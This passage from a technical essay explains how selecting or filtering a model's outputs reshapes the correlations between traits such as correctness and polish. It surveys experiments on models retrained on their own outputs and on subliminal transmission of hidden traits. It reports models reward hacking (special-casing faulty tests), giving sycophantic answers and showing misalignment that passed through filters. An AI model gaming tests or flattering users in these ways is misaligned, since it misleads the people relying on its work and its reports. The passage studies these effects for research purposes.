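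A clumsy answer can reach the top half only if it is unusually correct. An answer one standard deviation below average in polish must be at least one above average in correctness, and such survivors average 1.53 above. An answer two standard deviations above average in polish survives almost regardless of its correctness, so these survivors average only 0.06 above. Polish has not made any answer less correct. Even the most polished survivors are slightly more correct than the pool, and they look worse only in comparison with the clumsy survivors.

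This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, who discussed diabetes and gallbladder inflammation among hospital patients in 1946. Either condition can put a person in hospital, so the two can be related among patients even if they are independent in the general population. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) retells a simpler example, in which some guests at a party develop a fever, either from tainted sandwiches or from flu they caught beforehand. Among the feverish guests, those who avoided the sandwiches must have had flu, so the two causes are negatively related. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as fever, a collider. They call the distortion from looking at only some of its values collider bias.

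Selection can make a strong positive correlation look weak. Sackett and colleagues studied 1,787 students who had passed a Belgian admissions process for medicine and dentistry. The process combined scores from a science test, a cognitive ability test and other measures into one total, and about 30% of applicants passed. Among the students who passed, the science and cognitive ability scores had a correlation of only 0.13. After adjusting for selection on the total, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.46 among all applicants.

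They also simulated 1,000 cases, each with several measures, to compare selection rules. Measures A, B and C had correlations of 0.50 with one another, and D was unrelated to any of them. Every rule kept half the cases.

| Selection rule | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| C alone | 0.42 |
| A, then B | 0.35 |
| A alone | 0.33 |
| 10A + B | 0.25 |
| A + B + D | 0.20 |
| 3A + B | 0.13 |
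| A + B | 0.05 |

The distortion is greatest when A and B count equally. Selection can make a positive correlation negative only if ab is larger than ρ and the selection is strict enough. Keeping the top 30% on A + B would change the correlation from 0.50 to −0.15.

A reward model's score resembles the sums in this table, since it reduces many traits to one number with weights that nobody has written down. Two separate filters change the correlation between traits much less. If correctness and polish are independent and each has its own cut-off, they remain exactly independent, because passing one check gives no information about the other. A developer who runs a correctness checker and then a readability filter can therefore avoid a trade-off that a single combined reward would create.

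### When selection strengthens a correlation

Restriction can also raise a correlation, as Levin pointed out in the journal *Psychometrika* in 1972. The indirect formula allows this in two ways.

Selection can strengthen the correlation between two traits when the score is related to only one of them. Suppose the number of examples in an answer has a correlation of 0.50 with its length, and the score has a correlation of 0.7 with length but none with the number of examples. Keeping the top half on the score raises the correlation between examples and length to 0.60. Selection removes some of the variation in length that is unrelated to the number of examples, so the number of examples accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

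Selection can make independent traits positively correlated when the score rewards one and penalizes the other. If correctness and length are independent and the score is correctness minus length, equally weighted, keeping the top half gives a correlation of +0.47 between them. Long answers survive only if they are unusually correct, so longer answers in the selected set tend to be more accurate. An analyst might conclude that longer reasoning helps, when the length penalty produced the whole association.

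Levin's result concerned selection on an unmeasured third variable. McGuire (1986), in *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection*, used a small data set to show that direct selection can also increase a correlation if it increases the spread of the predictor. The easiest way to do this is to keep both ends of the range and drop the middle. *Direct Selection* gives the example of a researcher who drops everyone within half a standard deviation of the average, which raises the u ratio to 1.26.

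Something similar happens when a developer keeps the best and worst of several samples, for instance to build pairs of good and bad answers. If there are four samples per prompt, the scores are normally distributed, and both kept answers go into one dataset, the u ratio for answers to a given prompt is about 1.25. A correlation of 0.50 between the score and a trait then rises to 0.58. If the score is the sum of correctness and polish, and the two are independent in the pool, their correlation in the kept answers is about +0.22. Keeping only the best answers by the same score would make that correlation negative.

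### Where the formulas hold and where they fail

The invariance given score and prompt is exact for any kind of trait and any shape of distribution. The formulas also require linearity and equal variance. They don't require normal distributions, but the usual values of u, such as 0.603 for the top half, are correct only for normally distributed scores.

This matters for best-of-n, which picks a maximum instead of applying a fixed cut-off. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) sets out David and Galambos's classical results for this case. When two variables jointly follow a bell curve, picking the case with the highest value of the first multiplies the variance of the second by 1 − ρ² + ρ²u². *Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook as *Direct Selection*, gives the same expression for selection on a third variable, so the formulas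 carry over to maxima as long as u is calculated for them.

Best-of-4 and keeping the top quarter of a large pool both keep one answer in four, but the u ratio is 0.70 for best-of-4 and 0.49 for the top-quarter rule. Best-of-4 has the higher ratio because it returns an answer even when all four samples are poor. If correctness and polish are independent before selection, their correlation afterwards is −0.34 with best-of-4, about −0.54 with best-of-16, and −0.61 with the top-quarter rule.

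Skewed scores are more troublesome. Brewer and Hills (1969), in *Univariate Selection*, found that the standard formula's estimates got worse as skew increased, and that the direction of the error depended on which tail the selected sample came from. A calculation with an exponential distribution, which has most values near the bottom and a long upper tail, illustrates the effect of the tail. Discarding the lower half leaves the spread unchanged, so a correlation of 0.50 stays at 0.50. If the distribution is flipped so that most scores are near the top, the same cut reduces the u ratio to 0.20 and the correlation to 0.11. A judge that gives most answers nearly full marks would produce scores of the second kind.

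These figures still assume linear relationships and equal scatter. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested what happens when these assumptions fail. They applied several selection rules to test scores from 913 schoolchildren, then used the direct formula in reverse to estimate the original correlation. When selection also depended on a second variable, the estimates could be off by 37% even though 70% of the children remained. The formula can still be right by chance, because it only needs the ratio of slope to scatter to be the same before and after selection, and errors in the two can cancel.

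With yes-or-no traits and a pass/fail filter, an exact formula replaces the linear one. Suppose two independent traits occur in shares A and B of the pool. Let p₁₁ be the pass rate of outputs with both traits, p₀₀ of outputs with neither, p₁₀ and p₀₁ of outputs with only the first or only the second, and P the overall pass rate. Nguyen and colleagues show that the covariance among the outputs that pass is

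A(1 − A) × B(1 − B) × (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / P²

The sign of the correlation that selection creates depends on how the traits combine to affect the chance of passing. Suppose two traits occur independently, each in half the pool. If 10% of outputs with neither trait pass, 30% with one and 90% with both, each trait triples the chance of passing and selection creates no correlation. If the rates are 20%, 50% and 80%, each trait adds 30 percentage points, and the correlation among passing outputs is −0.10. If they are 10%, 20% and 80%, the traits help much more together than separately, and the correlation is +0.13. The common summary of Berkson's paradox, that selecting on two good qualities makes them negatively correlated, is therefore too simple for yes-or-no traits.

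Nguyen and colleagues prove that when both traits raise the pass rate, a negative association between them must appear among the passing outputs, the failing outputs, or both. When each trait triples the chance of passing, the negative association appears among the failing outputs. A developer who analyzed only the rejected outputs could therefore find a trade-off that existed in neither the pool nor the training data.

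In the extreme case, a perfectly accurate checker selects only correct answers. Correctness then no longer varies, so its correlation with any other trait is undefined. The other traits correlate with each other as they did among the correct answers in the pool.

### Correlations within and between prompts

All these calculations apply most directly to answers to a single prompt. Across a dataset, the covariance of two traits divides into a part between prompts and a part within them, just as the selection differential did:

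total covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within a prompt

Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects which answer it picks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared GPT-5's grades, on a scale from 0 to 100, with reference scores. The data had 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts.

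Prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% in the reference scores. By these figures, differences among answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47. Choosing the answer the judge graded highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The judge used only about 20 different grades, and gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade about two-thirds of the time. Breaking ties at random weakens selection, and so weakens its effect on correlated traits. The four answers came from differently configured models, so the split between and within prompts might differ for repeated samples from one model.

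An overall correlation can also hide the effect of best-of-n. Suppose 80% of the variance in both correctness and polish lies between prompts, the prompt averages have a correlation of 0.5, and the two traits are uncorrelated within each prompt. The overall correlation is then 0.40. Selecting the best of four outputs by the sum of the two traits lowers the correlation within prompts from 0 to −0.34, but lowers the overall correlation only to 0.37. An analyst who compared the overall correlations would probably conclude that selection had changed little.

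An analyst cannot check how traits are related within prompts from the selected answers alone, because best-of-n leaves only one answer per prompt. The check requires the full pool of answers, or several runs of best-of-n on the same prompts. Applying a single threshold across the whole pool affects the covariance both within and between prompts. It also changes the mix of prompts, so it can create an association between traits across prompts even when the traits are unrelated within every prompt.

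### What a model can learn from the altered relations

Checking traits one at a time would not reveal these changes. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that filtering artificial medical records brought individual variables, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, closer to their real distributions but increased the error in the correlations between variables by 3–6%. The increase was small, and the filter selected for resemblance to real records, but the result shows that the distributions of single variables can improve while the correlations between them become less accurate.

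Fine-tuning on selected texts makes the combinations of traits in those texts more probable. In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to see whether they had learned a correlation created by selection. A person's sex is unrelated to their year of birth, but the two are correlated among people with Wikipedia biographies, because women in earlier periods had much less access to the resources that fame requires. McMilin gave the models sentences about a person who was a child or a teenager in a certain year, with the pronoun missing. The models gave female pronouns more probability when the year was later, with a correlation above 0.75.

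That pattern could have many causes, but comparing the models helps narrow them down. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. When the sentences mentioned a Reddit forum instead of a year, the relation between the forum and the predicted pronoun was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. The models' training data also differed in other ways, and some forum topics are not gender-neutral, so McMilin calls for more robust tests. In a follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), model size had no clear effect on how strongly the models learned the association. Both studies concern text that people wrote, so they offer only indirect evidence about models trained on their own outputs.

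A model fine-tuned on its own filtered outputs could learn to polish its wrong answers more often than its correct ones. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are correct, half are polished, and the two traits are independent. If a filter rejects only answers that are neither correct nor polished, all the wrong answers it keeps are polished, compared with half of the correct ones, and the correlation between correctness and polish is −0.5. The model can reproduce this pattern only to the extent that it can tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the negative correlation may be weaker in its own answers than in the selected set.

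Despite the negative correlation, the model does not have to give up one quality to get the other. Answers that are both correct and polished make up a quarter of the pool and a third of the selected set. A model that learned the selected distribution exactly would produce more of them than before, even though the two traits would now be negatively correlated.

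## What models trained on selected outputs pick up in experiments

A model may not learn a difference as small as the rise in flattery from 10% to 14%, and self-training can change its behavior even without selection. Many experiments show that a trait changed in the trained model, but far fewer show that selection caused the change.

### Misbehaving models retrained on their own answers

Africa and Mani also report 602 training runs in the study where they prove their proposition about selection and misaligned outputs, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They first fine-tuned seven freely downloadable models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 models that each had one of four known faults. Some had learned reward hacking, or cheating on how a task is graded, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program. Others were trained on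 subtly reckless financial advice and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The sycophantic models were trained on about 20 examples in which a user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it, and they went on to confirm wrong answers too. The rest had learned a spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a positive rating.

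Each faulty model then answered a new set of prompts, 500 in the paper's worked example. The researchers turned the answers into training data, fine-tuned the model on that data and measured the fault again. They compared seven methods for making a model's outputs consistent with each other, only three of which discard outputs. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. Diverse decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model ranks highest. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the answer the model gives when prompted to reason step by step or to reply in a structured format.

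In self-refinement the model revises a draft, and in self-rewarding it attaches its own grade to a single answer, so neither method chooses between candidates. The other two methods change the training objective instead of the data. They cut reward hacking by about 50 percentage points but left models scoring barely above chance on a test of general knowledge, so part of the drop in reward hacking may reflect damage to the models.

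The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its last two rows come from additional experiments.

| Training data | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
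| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| One answer per prompt, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Best answer by an external reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

Before this retraining, the average rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for the spurious correlation and 78% for sycophancy. Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which each fault became less common. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, the spurious correlation in 50%, as expected by chance, and sycophancy in only 25%.

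### How much of the change selection explains

To separate the effect of selection from that of self-training, Africa and Mani trained some models on a single answer per prompt, without scoring or filtering. They generated each answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the other methods. Most of the improvement on these two faults therefore doesn't require selection.

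Selecting with the external reward model is closest to ordinary rejection sampling. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that a publicly available reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. They used the same four base models and the same number of seeds as in the runs without selection, so the difference between the two rows of the table gives a rough estimate of what selection added, which is 2.2 points for sycophancy and less than one point for each of the other faults.

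Africa and Mani conclude that the selection or scoring step is what increases sycophancy, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The two largest increases came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose between answers, while diverse decoding does choose and slightly reduced sycophancy. In comparisons matched by model and seed, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than training without selection did. Sycophancy fell in 2 of 20 runs with the external reward model and in 6 of 20 without selection, a gap that chance could easily produce. Most of the selection methods also sampled their answers at random, while the control used greedy decoding. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this difference from the effect of selection.

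A further experiment, which varied the number of candidates in a test of reward hacking on an 8-billion-parameter model, is evidence against a simple explanation based on selection. With a single candidate there is nothing to select, yet the three methods tested reduced reward hacking by 15 to 22 points. With 16 candidates, the reductions were only 7 to 10 points. With two candidates, diverse decoding increased reward hacking by 10 points.

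In the other check, the researchers sorted candidate answers by score and measured how common the fault was in each tenth. According to their proposition, selection should have little effect if the fault is about equally common at every score, and it roughly was. In most cases the rate varied by less than 10 percentage points from the top-scoring tenth to the bottom. For reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter model under diverse decoding, the rate stayed between 47% and 56%, so even training only on the best-scoring tenth would have changed the rate in the data by less than 9 points. Yet reward hacking rose in all ten runs with models of that size, by 23 points on average.

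The clearest exception was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Its top-scoring answers contained somewhat less reward hacking than its lowest-scoring ones. The paper describes this slope as consistent with the increase seen in the larger models, but under the proposition the slope implies a decrease. Reward hacking in the smaller model did fall, by about 15 points. Selection can explain only part of that drop, because the rate of reward hacking varied only between about 86% and 93% across scores.

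Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to what they call distributional shift, meaning that the training answers differ from what the model would normally write even when nobody has chosen among them. Greedy decoding can cause such a shift. If a model has many different ways of cheating, greedy decoding could leave most of them out because no single one may be the most probable answer, but it will reproduce flattery that nearly always uses the same words. The researchers found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. Sampling at a low temperature, a setting that favors probable tokens, has a milder effect of the same kind. It reweights the model's outputs by their own probability, so in the terms of the Price equation it is also a kind of selection, but it happens before any score is applied.

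The source of the answers also mattered. When the researchers replaced half of the training answers with ones from an 8-billion-parameter model without the fault, the fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39 points. With answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, the fall shrank from 24.9 to 2.4 points. But these sizes are doubtful. The starting figures of 19.5 and 24.9 should be equal, because both come from conditions with nothing replaced. The appendix also gives an initial reward-hacking rate of 23% for this experiment and the one that varied the number of candidates, so the rate could not have fallen by 39 points.

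The same procedure for making training data can also affect similar models very differently. Averaged over methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version, so a developer could not have predicted one change from the other.

### Four ways of choosing the same amount of data

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) compares each selection method with random selection from the same pool. The pool has about 300,000 prompts with responses from public chat, mathematics, coding and safety collections. These are general instruction data rather than repeated samples from one model, and they probably vary more in style and content than one model's answers to a single prompt would.

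All the models started from the same instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers tested random selection and three other methods. Loss-based selection favors responses to which the current model assigns low probability, quality-based selection favors responses with a high judge rating or similar score, and diversity-based selection spreads its choices over different subjects. They ran each with three seeds and several budgets.

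When the budget was 10% of the pool, loss-based selection gave a task score of 70.8 and quality-based selection gave 71.6, against 67.9 for random selection. Although their task scores were similar, the quality-based model refused 85.1% of harmful requests and the loss-based model refused 76.9%.

The researchers also labeled traits in the data, so readers can compare the traits each selector over-represented with the changes in the model. In the table, a ratio of 1.42 means the trait was 42% more common in the selected data than in the pool. Changes are measured relative to the model trained on randomly selected data.

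| | Loss-based | Quality-based | Diversity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers in the data (ratio) | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| Change in average answer length (tokens) | +18 | +23 | +5 |
| Agreement with the user's premise in the data (ratio) | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Change in sycophancy errors (points) | +3.8 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Refusal language in the data (ratio) | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Change in refusals of harmless requests (points) | +1.7 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
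| Change in refusals of harmful requests (points) | −4.3 | +3.9 | +1.1 |

The training data predict both the direction of the change and the order of the three selectors for length, sycophancy and refusals of harmless requests, but not for refusals of harmful requests. Loss-based selection made refusal language 25% more common in the training data, but the model refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal label may be too coarse, because it groups direct refusals with partial compliance and redirection, and doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could therefore be trained on more refusals and still learn to refuse the wrong requests.

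With only three selectors, each correct order has a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. Zeng and colleagues did not fit a rule on some selectors and test it on others, so they predict the direction of most changes but not their size. It is also hard to tell how large the changes are relative to noise. The overall drift measure is supposed to express each change in units of its variation between random seeds. On that scale, the reported 0.42 for loss-based selection would mean that all eight behaviors together moved by less than half the usual variation, which doesn't fit the paper's description of large drift. The results table gives the variation between seeds only for task scores.

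Drift was greater when the selectors kept less data. For loss-based selection, the same measure fell from 0.57 when they kept 1% of the pool to 0.29 when they kept 25%. The covariance rule predicts this, since a selected set must resemble its pool more closely as it includes more of the pool.

Researchers can also use selection to produce a trait deliberately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method developed by Aden-Ali and colleagues to select from 740,000 preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected response to a prompt. A small language model scored the pairs using a hidden prompt that described sycophancy or misalignment, and the researchers kept the 25,000 with the highest scores. Training on these pairs increased the chosen trait more than training on a random subset did. Aden-Ali and colleagues had found that pairs selected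 this way look unrelated to the trait, and that the effect carries over to models other than the one that did the scoring. Nobody rewrote any of the text, so the comparison with a random subset is good evidence that selection alone can change a model's behavior. But the scoring prompt described the trait, so the result doesn't show how often selecting by an ordinary quality score would have such an effect.

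### A filter that removes the act but keeps the reasoning

A developer who knows about an unwanted trait can filter out outputs that show it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the wrong case, and the researchers counted any such exception as a hack.

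The researchers first sampled answers with an added instruction that encouraged the model to pass the tests even by special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones without hacks and removed any hacks that remained. A language model checked the answers first, and the researchers then checked many by hand, catching two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 answers.

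The researchers trained one model on these answers with the instruction encouraging hacking still in the prompt, and unsurprisingly it hacked less than before. They trained another with the instruction removed. This model hacked significantly more than the original, even though every answer it had trained on was honest and the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained entirely on hacks with the instruction left in. One reader pointed out that this comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model trained with the instruction present may learn to hack mainly when told to.

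The most likely explanation is the reasoning that comes before each answer. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. One passage considered a workaround for the incorrect expectations before the model wrote the correct function. The filter checked only the final code, so it did not remove this reasoning. With the instruction removed, the model was being trained to reason about passing faulty tests without being asked to.

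The increase came from sampling under one prompt and training under another, not from selection, since both models trained on answers that had passed the same filter. But the experiment shows that a filter can remove every instance of a behavior while keeping a correlated trait that makes the behavior more likely. A filter that does not check the reasoning leaves the mix of reasoning among honest answers unchanged.

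Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same answers. Training without the instruction made GPT-4o hack more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But in every case, the model trained without the instruction hacked more than the one trained with it. Training on honest answers can evidently help a model that already hacks a lot, even when the reasoning in those answers is suspect.

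The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train a model on the final code alone, which would directly test whether the reasoning causes the effect.

### Traits that nobody can see in the data

In the coding experiment, a careful reader could find the suspicious reasoning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used training data with no such visible clues. They instructed a model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A filter discarded anything that did not fit a strict format, so only numbers and punctuation remained. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences and asked it about its favorite animal. It named owls substantially more often than it had before the training, and more often than a control model trained on numbers written without the instruction.

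The result held for several other animals and for trees, and also when the first model, called the teacher, wrote code or mathematical reasoning. In the experiment most relevant to safety, a misaligned teacher wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment, yet the student model trained on them gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Cloud and colleagues tried to find the hidden traits in the data with language-model classifiers, by showing a model many examples at once, and by reading the data themselves, but none of these methods worked reliably.

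Transmission depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both were trained from the same checkpoint.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain this condition. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small change in parameters, d. To a first approximation, its outputs differ from the base model's by Jd, where the matrix J records how much each parameter affects the outputs. A student that starts from the base model and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

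d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's general direction, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is a different matrix and the argument fails. The theorem concerns one tiny step, so it doesn't say how strong any particular preference will become.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Africa and Mani planned to include it as a fifth fault but dropped it because fewer than five of 25 runs produced a measurable preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another group also found the effect only with LoRA but took this as a clue to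 how it works. However, *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports transfer in a 4-billion-parameter model with every parameter trained.

Researchers agree somewhat about what the teacher contributes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data eliminated nearly all transfer, and adding it to an uninstructed model was enough to produce transfer.

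These findings apply to some kinds of self-training more than others. If a model samples answers and then trains on them under the same prompt, the teacher and student are identical, so the teacher has no trait that the student lacks. If the sampling model has an extra instruction, or comes from a later stage of training than the model being trained, the two differ but share a base model. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, for example, trained an earlier checkpoint on answers from a later one. Traits of the later model could have passed through the filter, although nobody has shown that any did.

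### A hidden preference in the score

A score can also bring a trait into a model that trains only on its own outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models, the students, write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been made to prefer a certain animal. The student then trained on these scores with GRPO, the method used in the trait hitchhiking experiments, and never saw any text written by the judge.

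The researchers paired each run with another from the same starting point whose judge preferred a different animal. This let them subtract what the two runs had in common, such as learning the list format. They needed to do this because the shared movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait signal.

One study tested 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two before applying any judge. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved toward its judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate. Six of those 17 used lists containing only numbers. In two combinations tested further, removing the part of the reward on which the judges differed removed the effect.

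The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animal names by a factor of about 1.07. In several successful combinations, the student's choice of animal hardly changed. The researchers did not detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The same approach with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers did change the students' answers.

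Kim and Choi explain the transfer with a covariance much like the one that gives the selection differential. Let k be the amount by which a small training step on one output would shift the model's preference. Compared with training on a random sample from the pool, one small step on a selected set shifts the preference in proportion to

Cov(weight, k)

A list of numbers can have a high k for elephants without mentioning elephants. In the experiments with invented words, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. In the experiments with numbers, the signal was in the size of the numbers.

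Corrections based on measured traits therefore cannot be relied on to remove such an effect. An annotator who looks for elephants in lists of numbers will score every list zero, in both the pool and the selected set. The selection differential is then zero and the u ratio is undefined because the trait does not vary, so correction formulas that use these values cannot correct for the effect. A developer could reweight the selected set until its measured traits match the pool, but this removes only the part of k that those traits predict. Matching on length, for instance, would not remove a preference carried by the size of the numbers.

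Matching on more features may not solve the problem either. In *The Balloon Effect*, one teacher preferred ravens and another preferred snails. The researchers equalized the average first digit of the two teachers' numbers, and in other tests banned four or fourteen features from the data. In the paper's title, they say that subliminal traits "always slip through the channel left open", meaning through features that were not matched or banned.

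Testing the trained model can reveal a trait without anyone having to find it in the data, but only if the test covers the trait that changed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can shift toward a trait related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact preference may miss the change.

### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effect of selection, an experiment has to fine-tune one model on the selected outputs and another on a random sample of equal size from the same pool, then compare them. Apart from chance, the random sample has the same average traits as the pool, so the second model shows what self-training does without selection, and the difference between the two models is due to selection.

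Comparing a trained model only with its starting point can be misleading. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 attempts at long tasks, with or without rejection sampling. Across several benchmarks, the filtered version averaged 0.421, somewhat better than the original model, while the unfiltered version averaged 0.205, much worse than the original. Most of the filter's benefit therefore came from preventing damage, which a before-and-after comparison of the filtered model would not have shown. The experiment measured only ability, but the same design would work for flattery or hedging.

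*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows how incidental traits can complicate even a careful comparison. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems to compare GRPO with rejection sampling. Chaudhry fixed the hypotheses in advance, used the same set of samples for every version of rejection sampling, and ran three seeds for each.

Rejection sampling hardly changed the model's accuracy under greedy decoding, which started at 67.3% and ended between 65.9% and 69.6%. When the model sampled at random, accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but the model also became more likely to finish within the length limit and to state its answer on a separate line. In another run, Chaudhry used reinforcement learning to reward any completed answer in the right format, correct or not, and sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%. The gain from filtering for correctness may therefore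 have come entirely from formatting and from learning when to stop. The study had no control fine-tuned on random samples, which would have helped to settle this.

The filter also changed the mix of questions. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed, or 7.5%. A random sample from the whole pool would contain far more answers to hard problems, so the two models would be trained on different mixes of problems as well as differently chosen answers. Another control could draw answers at random while matching each prompt's share of the filtered set. Comparing the filtered set with this control would show the effect of selecting among answers to the same prompt, and comparing the two random samples would show the effect of the changed mix.

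The two groups also need the same sampling temperature, prompts and number of training steps. Experimenters can't always match everything. If selection favors long answers, the selected set will contain more tokens than a random set with the same number of examples, which is why Zeng and colleagues matched tokens instead. An experiment could include two random samples, one matched on the number of examples and the other on the number of tokens.

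Experiments need several seeds at every stage, including sampling the pool. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* used six seeds for generating data because the generation seed affected the results much more than the training seed did. Repeating the fine-tuning many times on one dataset would therefore make the results seem more precise than they are.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. When Africa and Mani compared multi-view consistency with training without selection, they found 7.2 points more sycophancy over 20 matched pairs (p = 0.042), which implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 15 points across pairs. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 35 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 2.2-point difference between the external reward model and training without selection would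 take about 360 pairs.

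## What repeated rounds of selection do

A small selection effect can compound over several rounds of expert iteration. In the flattery example, 10% of outputs initially flatter the user, and the pass rates are 60% for those and 40% for the rest. The odds of flattery are the share of outputs that flatter divided by the share that don't. Each round of filtering multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 1.5. If the model learns the new share exactly and the pass rates stay the same, the share of flattering outputs rises from 10% to 14.3%, 20%, 27.3%, 36% and 45.8% over five rounds.

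The increase per round grows from 4.3 points in the first round to 9.8 in the fifth, because a yes-or-no trait varies most when about half the outputs have it. A trait that starts at one output in a thousand would still be below 1% after five rounds but would reach half the outputs after about 17. Tests on a few hundred outputs per round could easily miss the early growth.

Constant pass rates are a strong assumption. If the checker always gives the same output the same verdict, and the model learns to reproduce the selected set perfectly, every output will pass in the second round and flattery will stay at 14.3%. The effect compounds only if the model learns flattery more readily than accuracy, or if the developer keeps supplying harder questions so that many answers still fail. In an intermediate case, where both groups' failure rates halve after every round, flattery reaches only 17.3%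 after five rounds.

### How selection uses up variation

When a score has many levels, outputs still differ in score after the first round of selection, but they differ less with each round. Suppose the score and a trait follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of every four outputs in each round. The next model's outputs then follow a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the selected outputs, and nothing else adds variation.

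The best of four outputs scores 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and the u ratio is 0.70, so the variance of the score falls by about half. The second round again gains 1.03 standard deviations, but each of these is only 0.70 times as large as at the start. In the third round they are 0.49 times as large, and so on. The gains form a geometric series with a finite sum:

total gain = 1.03 / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 3.4 starting standard deviations

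The table follows the first five rounds, with every figure except the correlation in standard deviations of the first pool.

| Rounds completed | Spread of the score | Rise in average score | Rise in average trait | Correlation of score and trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2.26 | 1.13 | 0.20 |
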